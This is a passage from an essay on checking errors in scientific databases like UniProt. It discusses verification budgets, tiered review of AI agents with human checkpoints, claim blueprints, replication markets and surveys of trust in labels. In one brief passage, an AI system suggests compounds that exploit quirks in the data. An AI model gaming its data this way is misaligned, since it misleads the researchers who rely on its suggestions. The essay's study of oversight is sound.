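The annotation rule has the highest product, but it is better to check the enzyme first because that takes only an hour. In 21 hours, a curator could check both and deal with an expected 400 wrong dependants. Checking 21 machine-generated names in the same time would deal with an expected 84, although each name is far more likely to be wrong.

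Real databases don't have good values for either input. Confidence scores often don't correspond to a chance of error, and many records don't name their source. The number of dependants also changes over time. When the yeast enzyme DAL3 got its wrong number in 1993, nothing depended on the entry yet, so it would have been near the bottom of the priority list. Software would have to recalculate priorities as copies appear, ideally before there are thousands.

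Checking only suspicious entries reveals little about the database as a whole, so some of the budget should still go to random checks. Managers can also combine the two methods. If software draws suspicious entries ten times as often as the rest, each suspicious entry should count a tenth as much in the estimate of the overall error rate.

### Checking a result when someone relies on it

Another option is to leave an entry unchecked until somebody needs it. If each of the more than 15,000 publications that mention UniProt depended on five proteins, checking those proteins at an hour each would take 75,000 hours, spread over thousands of research groups. Checking all the unreviewed entries due to stay in the database would take 140.6 million hours. The person relying on an entry also knows which detail matters. A chemist may need the exact reaction of an enzyme, while an ecologist may need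 only its general type.

This works best if users report what they find, as Percudani and colleagues did. Ma points out that each reader has to do the work of verification separately. If 50 groups each spend an hour checking the same enzyme and none of them reports the result to the database, the 51st has to start again.

The more serious objection is that with automated reuse, there may be no point at which anyone relies on a particular entry. Software that annotates a new genome copies thousands of statements at once. A developer who trains a model uses the entire database and may never open a record. A biologist who reads the model's output then cannot tell which entries to check.

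A database could treat some automated steps as reliance and require a check before an entry becomes the source for a rule or for copies. Copying only from checked entries greatly limits the spread of errors. Training is harder because it uses so many entries, and checking a random sample of the training data may be the best available substitute. No published trial seems to have compared checking entries when they are relied on with checking them in advance.

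### Proposals from 2026

Mo proposes sorting results into three tiers. Software would check every result for consistency, format and basic statistics. People would inspect random samples and anything the software flagged, and experts would fully review high-stakes claims. An AI agent would also have to stop for human review at set points, such as when it moves from exploring to testing a hypothesis, when its confidence drops or when it has used a certain amount of computing.

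Sampling in the middle tier can show how common a problem is but won't remove it. Mo describes a laboratory whose AI system suggests 10,000 compounds, of which 1%, or 100, exploit quirks in the data. A random sample of 100 compounds has a 63% chance of including at least one of these bad suggestions, but on average it would include only one. The laboratory would need good flags to find the other 99.

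Agents with a good record in a field would get lighter checks. This would save time, but Mo also notes that companies can change a model without telling its users. The record may then belong to a model that no longer exists, so the database would need to restart the stricter checks after each update.

Mo reports no trial of the whole system, though its parts are familiar. UniProt runs automatic checks on incoming data and gives some entries a full review, and Green and colleagues had curators inspect a random sample of their assistant's output. But databases seem to lack routine random sampling of entries that are already public. Mo accepts that the extra records and reviews could burden small research groups and create bottlenecks.

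Ma proposes that authors submit a blueprint with each paper, a graph that breaks the paper's argument into claims, evidence, assumptions and a few other types of item. Links show which items support or contradict others. Reviewers can attach objections directly to individual claims, and about a dozen automatic tests flag problems such as a claim marked as supported that no item supports.

A blueprint might have helped a biochemist catch the wrong label on the *E. coli* enzyme AllA. It would have linked the claim "AllA releases ammonia" to the paper on the enzyme's structure. The automatic test would have passed the claim because it had support. But a biochemist could have seen from that one link, without reading the rest of the paper, that a structure doesn't show which reaction takes place.

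Ma has built a working prototype and used it to map the argument of the paper proposing it. Mathematicians have used Leanblueprint to coordinate real projects, but there Lean's kernel determines whether each piece is finished. Ma says the expected saving for other sciences is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Whether blueprints save time depends on how many people check a paper. If a blueprint takes the author ten hours and saves each checker half an hour, it saves time overall only if more than 20 people use it. Most papers get a few referees and perhaps no other careful reader. Earlier formats for structured claims stalled because authors did the extra work and got little in return. Ma hopes that AI agents will now do much of this work, but a system that can write a plausible paper can also write a plausible blueprint. Ma acknowledges this and claims only that some inconsistencies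 would be easier to spot.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, want markets to decide which results to test. AI agents would bet on whether a hypothesis will hold up, and the price would help laboratories choose experiments. For published results, they propose paying for replication as follows:

1. A finding starts to earn money, for example from licences.
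2. A contract holds back part of the income.
3. An independent laboratory, which doesn't know whose finding it is, receives a bounty for repeating the experiment.
4. If the result holds, the original team gets the rest of its money. If not, the system notifies everyone whose work depends on the finding.

This would reward work that currently earns researchers little credit, and the last step would deal with copies that aren't updated when the original is corrected. But most entries in public databases earn nothing, so there would be no income to hold back. Somebody else would have to pay the bounty, at around $100,000 for a protein structure. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that markets neglect basic research, and they suggest public funding and guaranteed payments from charities.

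They also discuss ways to cheat. A group could create thousands of fake agents to move a price, or the original team and the replicating laboratory could agree to share the money. Someone could also report an experiment that never happened, because a contract can't check what was done in a laboratory. Proposed remedies include verified identities, deposits that cheats would lose, and instruments that sign their own measurements. Together these would require a lot of new infrastructure, and deposits favour institutions with money to spare.

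In 2015, Dreber and colleagues reported on markets in which psychologists bet on whether 41 published findings would replicate. The final prices predicted the right outcome 71% of the time, which is accurate enough to help decide what to test first but much too unreliable to replace the test.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes artificial prediction markets, simulations in which software agents trade to produce a probability. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rajtmajer and colleagues as evidence that such agents can predict replications. If the agents all learned from the same literature, though, using many of them may add little to what one would contribute.

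Any such market needs experiments to settle the bets. An organiser can replicate a few claims chosen at random and refund the bets on the others, which gives traders a reason to price all the claims honestly. Mo objects more broadly that science lacks the capacity to check results, not the incentive. Markets could still direct existing capacity to better uses, but they wouldn't create much more unless the payments led somebody to build laboratories.

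*Traxia* (2026) proposes a related scheme that uses reputation instead of money. An agent or institution stakes some of its reputation on an open question, and an agent whose answer passes review receives it. Whoever posted the question has 14 days to dispute the award to a human panel. Relying on review takes fewer resources than replication, but a convincing wrong answer could win.

The full markets, with prices, contracts and paid replication by AI agents, remain untested. Of these proposals, random sampling would require the least change, and a database could start it next month with its current curators.

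### What surveys show about trust

Labels help only if users pay attention to them, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do. Surveys mostly cover AI in research generally, and few researchers have observed scientists using database entries.

In a 2023 *Nature* survey of about 1,600 researchers, 69% said AI tools could lead to more reliance on pattern recognition without understanding, and 53% said careless use could produce irreproducible research. These concerns don't seem to stop researchers from using the tools. The publisher Wiley found that the share of researchers using AI rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share worried about errors and hallucinations rose from 51% to 64%. Both surveys measure opinions, and neither measures how often researchers check results.

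In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about two thirds of Americans said AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. People can support that role without believing a finding that no person has checked, which the question didn't cover.

### Whether users heed labels and scores

The clearest evidence on labels comes from research on preprints. In experiments published in 2022, Wingen and colleagues showed research findings, described as either preprints or peer-reviewed articles, to people without scientific training, who found both about equally credible. When the researchers added a short explanation of what a preprint is, participants trusted the preprints less. The word "unreviewed" on a UniProt entry may also need explaining, since a newcomer could easily take it to mean that a review is on its way.

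Scientists know more about such labels and say that verification matters to them. In 2020, Soderberg and colleagues reported a survey of 3,759 researchers, who rated open data and independent checks of the claims among the most important signs of a preprint's credibility. Researchers may look at different things when they are busy than the ones they say they value.

Confidence scores have had mixed results. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI system. Participants followed the system more often when it displayed high confidence, but their final predictions were no more accurate. This was partly because they had little knowledge of their own to add when the system's confidence was low. A protein specialist might do better. Users must also understand what a score means, and many misread AlphaFold's ipTM.

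Users who trust unreviewed entries too much build on errors, while those who trust reviewed entries too little waste time they could spend checking unreviewed ones. Suppose that 20% of unreviewed entries and 1% of reviewed ones are wrong. A biologist who accepts 100 unreviewed entries without checking will build on about 20 errors. One who spends an hour checking each of 100 reviewed entries will find about one error, when the same 100 hours could have uncovered about 20 in the unreviewed section.

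There is less research on undertrust in databases. To be safe, some biologists exclude all Gene Ontology annotations that software assigned. In 2012 Škunca and colleagues compared older software annotations with experiments published later, and found the annotations about as reliable as those that curators had inferred without direct experimental evidence. Users who kept the curators' inferences but excluded the software's were therefore rejecting annotations of similar quality. This is undertrust in unverified entries, and it doesn't show whether users also doubt entries that an expert has checked.

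A label about origin may cause that kind of doubt. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that that person had used AI for their work. The tasks were not scientific, so the result may not carry over to database entries. If it does, users might doubt a protein name from ProtNLM even after a curator had confirmed it. A database can reduce this risk by showing separately who or what produced a statement and who has checked it.

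In a simple, direct test, researchers could give biologists the same entries with different review labels and scores, include some known errors, and record which entries the biologists check before using them. This would measure both kinds of mistake at once.
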